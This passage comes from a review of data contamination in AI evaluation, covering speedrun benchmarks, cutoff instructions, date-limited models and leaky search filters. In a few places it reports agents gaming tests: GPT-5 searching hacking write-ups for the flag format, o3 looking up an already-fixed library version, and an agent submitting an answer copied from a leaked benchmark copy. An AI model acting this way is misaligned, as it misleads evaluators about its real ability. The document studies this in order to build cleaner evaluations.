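Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small version of the language model GPT-2 as fast as possible. Entrants must reach a fixed level of prediction error using a single machine with eight H100 processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they set 21 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each record comes with its complete training script and a description of what changed.

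The benchmark turns these records into 19 tasks. The agent receives the script for one record and tries to make it faster, and the next record shows what human competitors achieved from the same starting point. The score is the share of their improvement that the agent recovers:

(*t*ᵢ − *t*′) / (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₊₁),

where *t*ᵢ is the time of the record it starts from, *t*ᵢ₊₁ the time of the next record and *t*′ the agent's own time. If the starting record takes 10 minutes, the next one takes 8 and the agent reaches 9, the score is 0.5.

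Each record is thus the later solution to the task before it, so the dating rule needs a separate *s* for every task. Entrants also build on one another's work, so a late script contains many of the earlier improvements, and a model that has learned it may know much of the answer to a whole series of tasks. All 19 tasks fail the date check for any model whose training data runs past May 2025. New records could supply new tasks, but these would also fail the check for models trained on later data.

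Zhao and colleagues tested four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with five search strategies and six levels of hints, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 6,840 runs. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human improvement on average. With a pseudocode outline of the next record, o3-mini recovered about 40%, and with all three kinds of hint it reached 46% under the best search strategy. Describing the solution in the prompt therefore more than doubled the score, but the agent still missed over half of the improvement.

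The paper acknowledges that many of the records may have been in the models' training data. If so, the models made little use of them. Without hints, agents often left the script almost unchanged, whereas a model reciting the next record would have produced something close to that record. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others, although Li and colleagues list its cutoff as January 2025, about seven months after the speedrun began. The scores are an imperfect measure of memory, because a model may remember an improvement and still write code that crashes. As models become better programmers, the same memories could raise their scores much more.

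One further test shows that a model can have information without being able to use it. The twelfth record depends on FlexAttention, a software module released in August 2024. Zhao and colleagues suspected that R1 and o3-mini did badly on this record because their training data predated the module, so they added an explanation of it with usage examples to the prompt. The scores fell slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07 for R1 and from 0.10 to 0.06 for o3-mini.

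### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An evaluator who runs short of recent problems could use older ones and tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li and colleagues tested this with nine models and 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus (one section of the paper says 470). Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model could have learned the outcomes, and the other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast the older questions no better than the newer ones.

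The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, but all nine models still did significantly better on the older questions, which they were supposed to know nothing about.

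Leaked knowledge is a much better explanation than difficulty for the models' worse scores on the newer questions. Li and colleagues compared early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones (lower is better). That difference of 0.011 is small beside the models' remaining gap, which averages about 0.07. The paper also looks at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which resolved before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have seen. Each model's accuracy also dropped sharply at its own cutoff.

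Even this paper makes a dating error. It says Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have learned the outcome of a question about an Israel–Lebanon ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Yet it lists the model's cutoff as January 2025, and the reasoning it quotes cites a report from 25 November 2024. One misplaced example doesn't overturn the result, but it shows how easily a question can be placed on the wrong side of a model's cutoff.

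The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest this is because heavily reported events leave a stronger trace in the model. That seems plausible, but they didn't measure how often each event appeared in the training data.

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem either. Under the cutoff instruction, an automated check found no information from after the cutoff in more than 98% of the written reasoning. The check's results matched human annotations on 94% of a small sample, so it probably missed few obvious violations. Yet the forecasts on older questions were still too good. The gap was larger for the three models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the other six (0.067). The paper attributes this to their training, which rewards both correct answers and orderly reasoning,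 but with only three such models the difference could have other causes.

This finding weakens any check that relies on reading a model's reasoning, such as the log search by Feng and colleagues. Such a search can catch an agent that names its source, but finding no source in the log does not show that the model had not learned the solution in training.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested the same kind of instruction on general knowledge. They wrote two versions of it and gave them to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered three sets of questions:

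- 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who was US president as of a given date. The instruction succeeded in about 82.5% of cases.
- 303 words with new meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70.0%.
- 689 questions where a later event had changed the answer indirectly. A model told to stop at 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. The success rate was about 19.2%.

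The scoring for word meanings was lenient, because an answer counted as a success if it was closer to the old meaning than the model's original answer, even if it was still closer to the new one. The drop on the third set matters more. The models could often withhold a fact when asked for it directly, but they rarely removed its influence on their answers about other things.

On this third set, the reasoning models did much better than the others. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in about 70% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in about 50%, compared with 20% or less for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The two studies measure different things, which is why this result seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning models are worse at ignoring what they learned in training. Gao and colleagues offered two answers, one that fitted the earlier date and one that fitted the present, and checked whether the model switched.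 A model trained on data about the pandemic can work out which answer it is meant to give, and that training may even help. A forecasting task doesn't reveal the expected answer in this way, so any accuracy that the older evidence can't explain suggests the model is still using later information from its training.

Research problems resemble the indirect questions. When an evaluator asks for a proof, the model may already have learned the direction of the answer, the right auxiliary result or that a certain approach works. It can use any of these without mentioning their source. The difference between business and political questions also suggests that a famous solution would be harder to suppress than an obscure one.

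The size of the error in forecasting may not carry over to research problems. Knowing one fact can greatly improve a yes/no forecast, but a proof may need dozens of correct steps, and a model that remembers only the outcome still has to find them. On problems with short answers, such as a single counterexample, the leak could distort results nearly as much as in forecasting. Research also lacks the controls that made the forecasting study convincing, since there is no set of early human attempts to show whether problems solved before and after a cutoff were equally hard. The instruction could also cause an evaluation to underestimate a model's ability if the model holds back an old theorem because it has the date wrong.

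### Models trained only on older text

A developer can avoid the problem by training a model only on text written up to a chosen date. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues released an early series of such models in *Time Machine GPT* (2024), for studying how language changes and for testing forecasts. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes another series, in which each year's model is made by training the previous year's model further on the new year's text. This avoids training each model from scratch and keeps later text out of earlier models.

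He and colleagues trained the ChronoGPT models from this series to follow instructions, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Large collections of example conversations are recent, which made it difficult to find suitable training data. Some of their conversations came from GPT-3, and most came from a collection assembled in 2024. They therefore had GPT-4.1 check each conversation for anything that people could not have known, or would not have considered important, before 2000, and kept only the roughly 425,000 that it passed with the highest confidence. They concede that the filter may make mistakes and that printed material can carry the wrong date.

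To check for leaks, the team gave each model a list of US presidents and asked it to name the next one. No model gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff. For elections within the period its training text covered, the models were right in 67 of 83 cases. The models with cutoffs in 2015 and 2016 failed to name Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election, although their training text covered his presidency. Since a model can fail to produce a fact that appears many times in its training text, the wrong answers on later elections are evidence against leaks but not proof.

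Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date protect against this much better than an instruction to forget, since they should have no later knowledge to suppress. An evaluator can also choose a version from before a solution appeared and test it on problems whose solutions current models have already learned. In principle, this would make decades of solved problems usable again.

Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are much less capable. ChronoGPT was trained on 70 billion tokens, while Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size, was trained on 2.2 trillion, about 31 times as many. An automated judge compared their answers to ordinary instructions and preferred the 1999 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct to the Qwen model 12.6% of the time. The 2024 version did best, at 16.8%. Because the versions improve over time, comparisons between dates are also harder to interpret.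 If a 2024 model solves a problem that a 2005 model can't, it may have learned the solution, or it may simply be a better model.

The same difficulty appears in a test by He and colleagues, who used several models to choose trades from stock-market headlines and compared their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. ChronoGPT-Instruct reached 0.95 and the best comparison model reached 1.76. They read this as evidence that at least 54% (0.95/1.76) of the apparent ability to predict returns survives without later knowledge. The other 46% could come from leaked knowledge, the larger models' greater ability, or both, and the experiment can't separate them.

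*SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) describes models trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages, with a separate version for each year from 2013 to 2025. Each version has its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built from today's text may have a single token for a recent scientific term, which would give an early model a faint clue about later work. The models match or outperform previous models at classifying and comparing documents, so a strict cutoff need not reduce performance on every task. But they are encoders, which turn a document into a list of numbers and don't write text, so they can't act as research agents.

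Gebhart and Funk also sort papers only by year of publication, so an evaluator would have to use the 2024 version for a problem solved in March 2025. They sort patents by year of application, but patent offices often publish applications later, so a model may learn about an invention before the public could have read about it.

If a model trained on text up to 2015 proved a theorem first proved in 2016, that would be strong evidence of rediscovery, because the model would be unlikely to have learned the proof in training. A failure would be of very little use in evaluating a frontier agent. ChronoGPT-Instruct is far smaller than current frontier models, and its developers removed computer code from its tuning data, so it would be poorly prepared to write a Lean proof or run an experiment whatever its cutoff. Its failure on a problem that GPT-5 solves wouldn't show that GPT-5 had remembered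 the answer.

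## Searching the literature as it stood on a past date

Researchers read while they work, so a test without search measures something narrower than research ability. The effect of search depends on the field. Frozen retrieval added almost nothing to the scores in the mathematics experiment by Yao and colleagues, but search matters a great deal in forecasting. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 predict news events one day ahead from an archive of older articles. It got 31% right when it could search without limit, about twice its score when it received only the results of a single search on the question's title.

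In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) argue for date-limited literature search in biomedicine. An agent needs earlier papers to learn what the variables in a dataset mean and how other studies handled them, but with open search it can look up the finding. The paper cites a test in which agents retrieved the published conclusion even though the evaluators had told them not to.

The usual compromise is frozen retrieval with a cutoff *r*. Search engines offer a cheap way to attempt this, by filtering pages on their dates. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, explains why this goes wrong. Let *W*_r be the web as it stood at *r*, and *W*_today the web now. The evaluator wants results from *W*_r, but the filter returns

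{ *d* found in *W*_today : date(*d*) ≤ *r* }.

This set excludes every page without a date, including pages that were online before *r*. It also includes pages whose text changed later but whose early date did not. For example, if a website turns its preview of a match into a report with the final score and keeps the original date, the report passes the filter.

### How much a date filter lets through

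El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured this failure on 393 resolved forecasting questions from Metaculus, setting the cutoff for each at the day the question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. The team ran the queries through Google with its "before:" filter and through DuckDuckGo with its date-range filter, and downloaded roughly 90 to 100 pages per question from each engine. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

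The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then scored each page from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it contained nothing from after the cutoff, or only something irrelevant such as a new copyright year. A score of 3 meant a major leak, where later information allowed a strong inference about the outcome, and a score of 4 meant the page gave the outcome directly.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with anything from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
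| Questions with at least one weak hint or worse | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with at least one major leak or worse | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The figures for questions are high partly because a question counts as affected if just one of its roughly hundred pages leaks. In the first version of their paper, El Lahib and colleagues also counted pages for Google. Of 38,879 pages, 1,214 (3.1%) had a major leak or worse, and 457 (1.2%) gave the answer. On average, each of the 161 affected questions had about three pages that gave the answer. An agent that opened ten of a question's hundred pages at random would open at least one of those three about a quarter of the time. Real agents likely face a higher risk, because they open the top results and a page that contains the answer probably matches the query well.

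Two annotators checked the model's scores on 134 pages. They agreed with 18 of its 23 top scores and rated the other five pages as major leaks, so the model sometimes scored a page too high but never gave a harmless page the top score. The sample is small, though. Only 1.2% of pages get the top score, so a false-alarm rate too low to show up in 134 pages could still account for many of those scores.

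The team then tested how much the leaks changed forecasts. They gave gpt-oss-120b 93 yes/no questions from 2025, each with at least one Google page that revealed the answer, and varied which pages the model could read. They again used the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The model averaged 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages (0.244). It averaged 0.108 with only the pages that scored 3 or 4 (0.10 in the abstract).

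To see what these numbers mean, suppose a forecaster gives the true outcome the same probability *q* on every question. Its Brier score is then (1 − *q*)². A score of 0.242 corresponds to

*q* = 1 − √0.242 ≈ 0.51,

which is hardly better than tossing a coin, and 0.108 corresponds to *q* ≈ 0.67. The gain on a typical question was larger than these averages suggest. The median scores were 0.102 and 0.014, which correspond to probabilities of 0.68 and 0.88 for the true outcome.

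This experiment shows how much leaks can affect forecasts when they exist and the forecaster reads little else, but it doesn't give the average error of a whole benchmark. The model that picked out the leaky pages also had access to each outcome, so it may have included some older pages that contained only correct guesses. If the effect applies only to the 41% of questions with an answer page, the average is roughly 0.41 × (0.242 − 0.108) ≈ 0.055.

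A separate check in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gave a similar result. A model predicted 150 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. It did as well as the market price at the cutoff when its search results came from stored snapshots, but beat the market by 0.052 when they were only filtered by publication date. The questions and search tools differed, so the agreement may be partly luck, but an average error of about 0.05 seems plausible for forecasting.

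Leaks are more common for older cutoffs because websites have had longer to update their pages. For questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, about 46% of the pages found on Google contained later information, compared with 27% for questions that opened in 2025. A date filter will therefore probably leak more for problems solved years ago, but leakage is still substantial for recent ones.

### How later information gets past the filter

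The simplest case is a page updated after the cutoff. One question, with a November 2021 cutoff, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017 but included updates through 2023. Similarly, a web page that tracks an open mathematical problem may be ten years old and still link to last month's proof.

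Search previews can reveal later information to an agent before it opens a page. Goel and colleagues found this when they tried the search service Brave in a simulation set on 30 January 2026. An agent searched for the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics, with results limited to pages dated no later than that day. Brave returned a fan-wiki page dated 9 January, and the preview text named all three medallists of a race that took place on 8 February. A tool that checks pages only when the agent opens them would have missed this leak.

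Related-content boxes can leak the answer even when the article itself is unchanged. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text leaked nothing, but the page also linked to newer stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. On a journal's website, a list of recommended or citing papers could reveal a later solution in the same way.

Some pages carry the wrong date. El Lahib and colleagues give the example of a page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining NATO in 2023. This page would pass both a search engine's date filter and an evaluator's own check of the date on the page.

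The last kind of leak comes from what a page leaves out. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer the answer. The audit never scored such a page above 3, because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement. Lists of open problems could leak similarly, since an agent that finds its problem missing from a current list might conclude that someone has solved it.

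### Search order as a leak

A search tool can reveal later events even if every document it returns is old. For example, a 2019 paper might contain a lemma that few people noticed. If someone uses the lemma to settle a famous conjecture in 2026, the paper gains hundreds of links and citations, and a search engine that ranks by popularity puts it near the top. An agent whose search is set to 2025 then reads only text from 2019, but it learns from the ranking which of several hundred papers matters.

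Restricting the content doesn't fix this. El Lahib and colleagues describe a forecasting benchmark by the company FutureSearch that returns only pages stored before the outcome but ranks them with today's Google. Its developers accept that this may bias the results. *OWE-Bench* reports that, in a direct test on matched pairs, its dated search slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff. The preference was about as strong as in live search, so the content cutoff did little or nothing to reduce it. Even a slight preference could matter a lot if an agent reads only the first five papers, though it may not matter if the agent reads fifty.

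An evaluator can avoid most of this by running their own search engine over stored documents. Goel and colleagues combine keyword search with an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The model finished training in mid-2025 and the test period starts in January 2026, so events in the test period could not have influenced which passages it treats as similar. A newer model might have learned to associate a conjecture with the technique that later proved it.

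The search tool must also not learn from later users. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) tested tools that retrieve data and remember which results helped with previous queries. Memory of earlier queries improved retrieval by about 5 to 19 points, and adding memory of later queries improved it by another 4 to 10. The collection of documents was the same throughout, so all of the extra gain came from the later queries. The experiment assumed that users always click on the right result, so it is a stress test and probably overstates the effect.

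*ForecastGym* avoids both problems by running the searches before the outcome is known and storing the results, which preserves the content and its order. An evaluator could do the same for open research problems today and use the stored results once someone has solved them. But this can't help with problems that are already solved, and the stored results cover only the queries run at the time.

### Building a dated search tool

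When a problem is already solved, an evaluator has to reconstruct the literature as it stood earlier. Current methods amount to six steps.

1. Collect stored copies of papers, web pages and posts, and record when each copy was made. A copy made on 3 February can't contain anything written later, whatever date the page displays.
2. Return the last version from before the cutoff. If a document has versions dated *d*₁ < *d*₂ < … < *d*ₙ, the tool returns the latest one with *d*ᵢ ≤ *r*, and nothing if *d*₁ > *r*. The title, abstract and comments must come from the same version, because a revised abstract may announce a solution that the old text lacks.
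3. Check the date of every result again before the agent sees it. If a date is incomplete, assume the latest day it could mean.
4. Remove forward links, such as lists of citing papers. Otherwise an agent can start from a legitimate paper from 2015 and reach the solution in one click. Current citation counts should go too, because they show which papers later became important.
5. Block the paper that contains the solution, under every identifier and address it has. This guards against a wrong date on the one document that matters most.
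6. Apply the cutoff outside the agent's control. *OWE-Bench* attaches it to every request, never shows it to the agent, and runs the search tools outside the sandbox, which has no network access of its own.

*BioStudyBench* applies most of this to biomedical research. In its 25 tasks, an agent must reproduce findings from published studies of public data. The tasks therefore test rediscovery on fairly routine questions, not famous open problems. The agent receives a neutral question, downloads the data itself and has up to 90 minutes to analyse it. One task is to determine whether a measure of body fat is associated with calcium deposits in the aorta, using data from a 2013–14 US health survey.

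Li, Karim and Gensbigler started their search for tasks with 404,019 PubMed records that first became public between July and September 2026. They chose these months because the latest training cutoff among their eight models was June 2026. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, which removed 95 candidates with earlier preprints. Some papers came out soon after the cutoff. The study on body fat appeared on 1 July, which may have been only a day after the cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, since Anthropic gives that date only as "June 2026".

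The agent can search eight services, including PubMed, the publication catalogues OpenAlex and Crossref, and the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. The tools send the cutoff date with each query, check the date of every record returned, and remove links to citing papers. For each task, they also block the source paper's identifiers and publisher URLs. General web search is off.

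The second date check is there because the databases may enter 1 January when a record lacks a month and day. Suppose a paper came out in August 2026 and the database has only the year. The record is then dated 1 January 2026 and passes a 30 June cutoff that it should fail. The error always makes a paper look older, so it increases the risk of leakage. Treating such dates as 31 December would prevent this, but would also exclude papers that did appear in the first half of the year. When selecting tasks, the team told its screening model to treat a date of exactly 1 January as a placeholder.

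Over the whole experiment, agents made 17,429 tool calls, which returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. The filter worked as designed, but the records could still have contained later information, because one with a wrong date or an updated abstract would also count as clean. The content audit in *OWE-Bench* is more informative. It found material that was too recent, or impossible to date, in 3 of 300 paper-search sessions. If those sessions were typical, the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 3%.

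Li, Karim and Gensbigler add a check after each run. They use two catalogues to look up every paper the agent came across or cited from memory, and flag those first published after the cutoff. This can catch later papers that got past the search filter or that the model remembered from training. But they concede that filtering by date can't guarantee that every source is free of answers.

They also ran every task without data or tools, and the models still passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks, compared with 56% to 95% with data and tools. The models could have passed without data even if they didn't know the papers. In a larger check, GPT-6 Sol saw only the questions from 2,131 papers published after its training cutoff. Among papers that reported an effect, it predicted the direction and statistical significance correctly 83% of the time, although it said it didn't know most of the findings.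 Its success rate was about the same for papers from July, August and September, which fits informed guessing better than memory. Among papers that found no effect, it was right only 16% of the time.

If the answer to a task is easy to guess, a correct answer is weak evidence of either leakage or good research. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking for precise numbers or choosing surprising results. A full proof of an open conjecture is much harder to guess.

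### Closed packages and replayed archives

An evaluator can give the agent a fixed collection of documents and disconnect everything else, instead of filtering live databases. One option is a closed package of documents that the evaluator selected for the task, as in *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Another is a replayed archive, a much larger dated collection that the agent can search only up to a chosen day. Goel and colleagues use an archive of news articles, and *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses one of Reddit posts.

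| Benchmark | What the agent has to judge or predict | What it can search | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ForeSci* | Promising directions, bottlenecks, plans and venues in AI research | 6,580 papers from four areas of AI | 30 Sep 2025, 31 Dec 2025 or a venue's deadline |
| *Proof of Time* | Citations, awards, researchers' next topics and benchmark scores | Paper records, publication histories and leaderboards | Jan 2025, or Sep 2025 for GPT-5.2 |
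| *FutureSim* | News events | 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources | Moves forward daily from 24 Dec 2025 |
| *Hindcast* | Outcomes of Polymarket questions | Reddit posts | Set separately for each question |

When every agent works from the same closed package of documents, a higher score can't come from a better search engine or a newer page. In *Proof of Time*, models without tools got almost none of the answers right when matching researchers to their later work, while agents with tools got about two thirds right. Since the package held only older publications, the gain had to come from better use of them. In *ForeSci*, the documents made little difference. GPT-5.2's answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they matched later developments, and they scored 0.619 without documents, 0.624 with a simple search of the package, and 0.636 to 0.648 when the model was part of a research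 agent.

Somebody has to choose what goes into a closed package, usually after the outcome is known, and this can bias the selection. Tian and colleagues kept papers partly for "future-facing signals", such as bottlenecks described in them. Someone judging these signals afterwards may favour the lines of work that succeeded. That would be like a biased search ranking, except that the less successful papers would be missing altogether. The team reviewed every task for leakage, but a reviewer can spot a later fact more easily than a selection of old papers that hints at the outcome.

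Choosing which papers to include is even harder for an open mathematical problem. If the published proof depends on a lemma from a distant field, including the lemma in the package gives the agent a large hint, but omitting it may make the problem impossible to solve. A package with thousands of papers makes the hint less obvious but takes more work to assemble and check.

Citation counts can also bring later information into a package. According to the main text of *Proof of Time*, the older papers in its package carry citation counts from October 2025, but an appendix sets the cutoff for most models at January 2025. If the main text is right, agents could see which older papers had gained citations in the nine months after the cutoff. Ye, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that working offline differs from how researchers and deployed assistants normally work.

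Replayed archives depend less on anyone's selection. In *FutureSim*, the agent decides when to move to the next day, and the software adds that day's articles to the folders the agent can read. The search tool ignores any request for a later date. GPT-5.5 reached 24.8% accuracy when new articles arrived daily, compared with 17.9% when the archive stayed as it was on the first day. For a long research task, an archive like this could let an agent follow its field for months, up to the day before the solution appeared.

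Gaps in an archive can lower an agent's score, and an evaluator who sees only the final score could blame the agent. Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister followed the betting market with a delay. They attributed this to their archive, which was less up to date and had no social media posts. Reddit has the opposite gap, with plenty of discussion but no dependable reporting. In *Hindcast*, search helped most models, but only on events that Reddit users had discussed beforehand. Search made the forecasts worse where the archive held only speculation.

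A monthly archive can also include edits made after the cutoff but before the snapshot. *Hindcast* uses Reddit snapshots that don't change after capture, and gives the model only posts written before the cutoff. If a user wrote a post on the 5th and edited it on the 20th, and the snapshot kept the edited text, a test with a cutoff of the 10th could include the later edit. Filtering by capture date is safer, but it can exclude up to a month of legitimate posts.

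News and Reddit posts are little help in proving a theorem. An archive for research problems would need old versions of preprints, journal articles, encyclopedia pages and forum threads. It would still lack most books, paywalled papers, seminar talks and conversations with colleagues, which the people who solved the problem may have relied on. A low score with such an archive is therefore weaker evidence about an agent's ability than a high score.

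Some evaluators try to regain coverage by searching the live web and screening each result. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) places a language model between the agent and its web tools to remove results that show signs of later knowledge. The paper acknowledges that this model may block an old article because it points strongly to the right answer, and may pass a later page that shows no obvious sign of its age. Blocking the old article is a serious error in a research test, because it removes the best legitimate evidence, which a good researcher would find.

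*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses both a stored archive and the live web. When an agent asks for ten results, five come from the archive and up to five from the live web after screening. If a document is in both, the agent gets the archived copy. The tool doesn't replace the web pages it withholds, so an agent that receives only six results might guess that someone has since written about the subject. An advantage of this design is that the evaluator can also run the agent on either source alone to measure how much the live pages contribute.

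None of these tools changes what the model learned in training, so their developers also choose events or papers from after the models' training cutoffs. Tian and colleagues checked 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for named things that appeared only after the cutoff. They read the 117 possible cases they found and counted none as a leak. However, the experiments with instructions to ignore later events showed that a model can use later knowledge without naming it. Li, Karim and Gensbigler expect their current tasks to become contaminated once models have training data from after September 2026.

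A training cutoff later than the retrieval cutoff also changes what the test measures. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the search tool stopped at 6 January 2026, but the training cutoff they used for GPT-6.1-sol was 30 June. The model may therefore have known almost six months of mathematics that the search tool excluded, and changing the search date would not remove any such knowledge.

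## Blocking the live web and checking what agents fetched

A dated search tool protects a test only if the agent has no other way to reach the web, but many agents have one. An agent with a command line can download pages directly unless the sandbox's network rules block it, and some models can search the web through a service their developer runs.

An agent may find answers by accident, for example when a search for background on a question returns a copy of the test with its answers. Agents also look for answers deliberately. CAISI reviewed records of its own evaluations and found that GPT-5 had downloaded write-ups of a hacking challenge and searched them for "HTB", which is part of the format of the secret string it had to submit. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to fix a bug in a software library, but it looked up the library's latest version, where the bug was already fixed. Telling agents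 not to look up solutions might prevent deliberate searches, but an agent could still come across answers while searching for background.

### Test questions in the search results

In August 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI published *Search-Time Data Contamination*, the first study of test answers that agents find while searching. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a page with the test's name in its address on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

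All three agents hit such a page on about 3.4% of the HLE questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, so the paper's headline figure of about 3% fits HLE best. The official HLE and GPQA datasets have restricted access on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies, which the agents found. In one log, an agent compared its answer with the one in the copy and submitted the copy's answer.

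On HLE, the agent Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. Those questions might have been easier, so the team reran the contaminated questions from all three tests with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which suggests that the copies had raised the scores.

CAISI's *Background* cites the 15% as a fall in the models' performance, which makes it look like the error in a whole score. It applies only to the contaminated questions. If it means percentage points, and holds for HLE, the effect on an agent's HLE score is roughly

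0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points.

This covers only Hugging Face. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages dated before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA again fell compared with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, so later pages had probably helped. But the date filter may also have removed legitimate older pages that had no date.

The counting method was crude. It missed every copy on another site or under a neutral name, and for HLE it looked for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". The team also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The 3% therefore describes one company's search service in mid-2025, and the rate for another service could be much higher or lower.

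### Three grades of leakage

A page can give away part of an answer without containing all of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three grades:

- Benchmark metadata leakage, in which the search results include an address that suggests a copy of the test, such as a dataset site or an exam-preparation site.
- Question-context leakage, in which the agent retrieves the wording of the question or the passage it came from, but no answer.
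- Explicit answer leakage, in which it retrieves the question together with the correct answer.

They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose full logs can be inspected, on six sets of medical and biological questions. They detected the first grade by matching addresses, the second by measuring text overlap, and the third by using a language model as judge. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

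| Question set | Questions | Any grade of leakage | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 30% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 48% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% |

The high figures for any leakage mostly reflect the lowest grade. The list of suspicious keywords includes "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could match. Retrieving explicit answers consistently raised accuracy, but suspicious addresses alone did not, nor did finding the question without the answer. On MedMCQA, the agent was right on about 95% of the questions whose answers it had retrieved.

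Wang and colleagues put the inflation on the HLE questions at up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%). The agent got 16 of those 77 right and 21 of the other 72, a difference that could easily be chance. It retrieved an explicit answer for only three questions, which could have added at most 2 points (3/149) to its score. On MedQA and MedMCQA, scores were instead higher on the questions with no sign of leakage. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are equally hard, but an agent probably searches more when a question is difficult and so comes across more suspicious addresses.

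Leaving out the 507 MedMCQA questions whose answers the agent retrieved gives a better estimate, and lowers its score from 87% to about 85%. The difference is small even though a quarter of the answers leaked, because the agent could answer most of those questions anyway. The difference was also small for Google's Gemini Deep Research, which scored 99% on MedQA with search and 97% without, even though it opened pages with the question and answer for 60 of the 100 questions.

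An agent has far more to gain from the live web on a research problem it can't solve alone. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the agents succeeded more than six times as often on the live web as closed-book. The middle grade of leakage would also work differently for research problems, because a recent page that states a solved conjecture is quite likely to describe how it was settled, while a page with the wording of an exam question may well omit the answer.

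Where the test questions came from matters more than the choice of search service. Valyu, an agent that draws on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions drawn from PubMed abstracts, it found leaked answers for 65 according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to its main text. Similarly, limiting a search tool to scholarly papers would help keep leaked answers out of an exam but not out of a test on research problems, since their solutions are published in papers.

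### Blocklists, allow-lists and gateways

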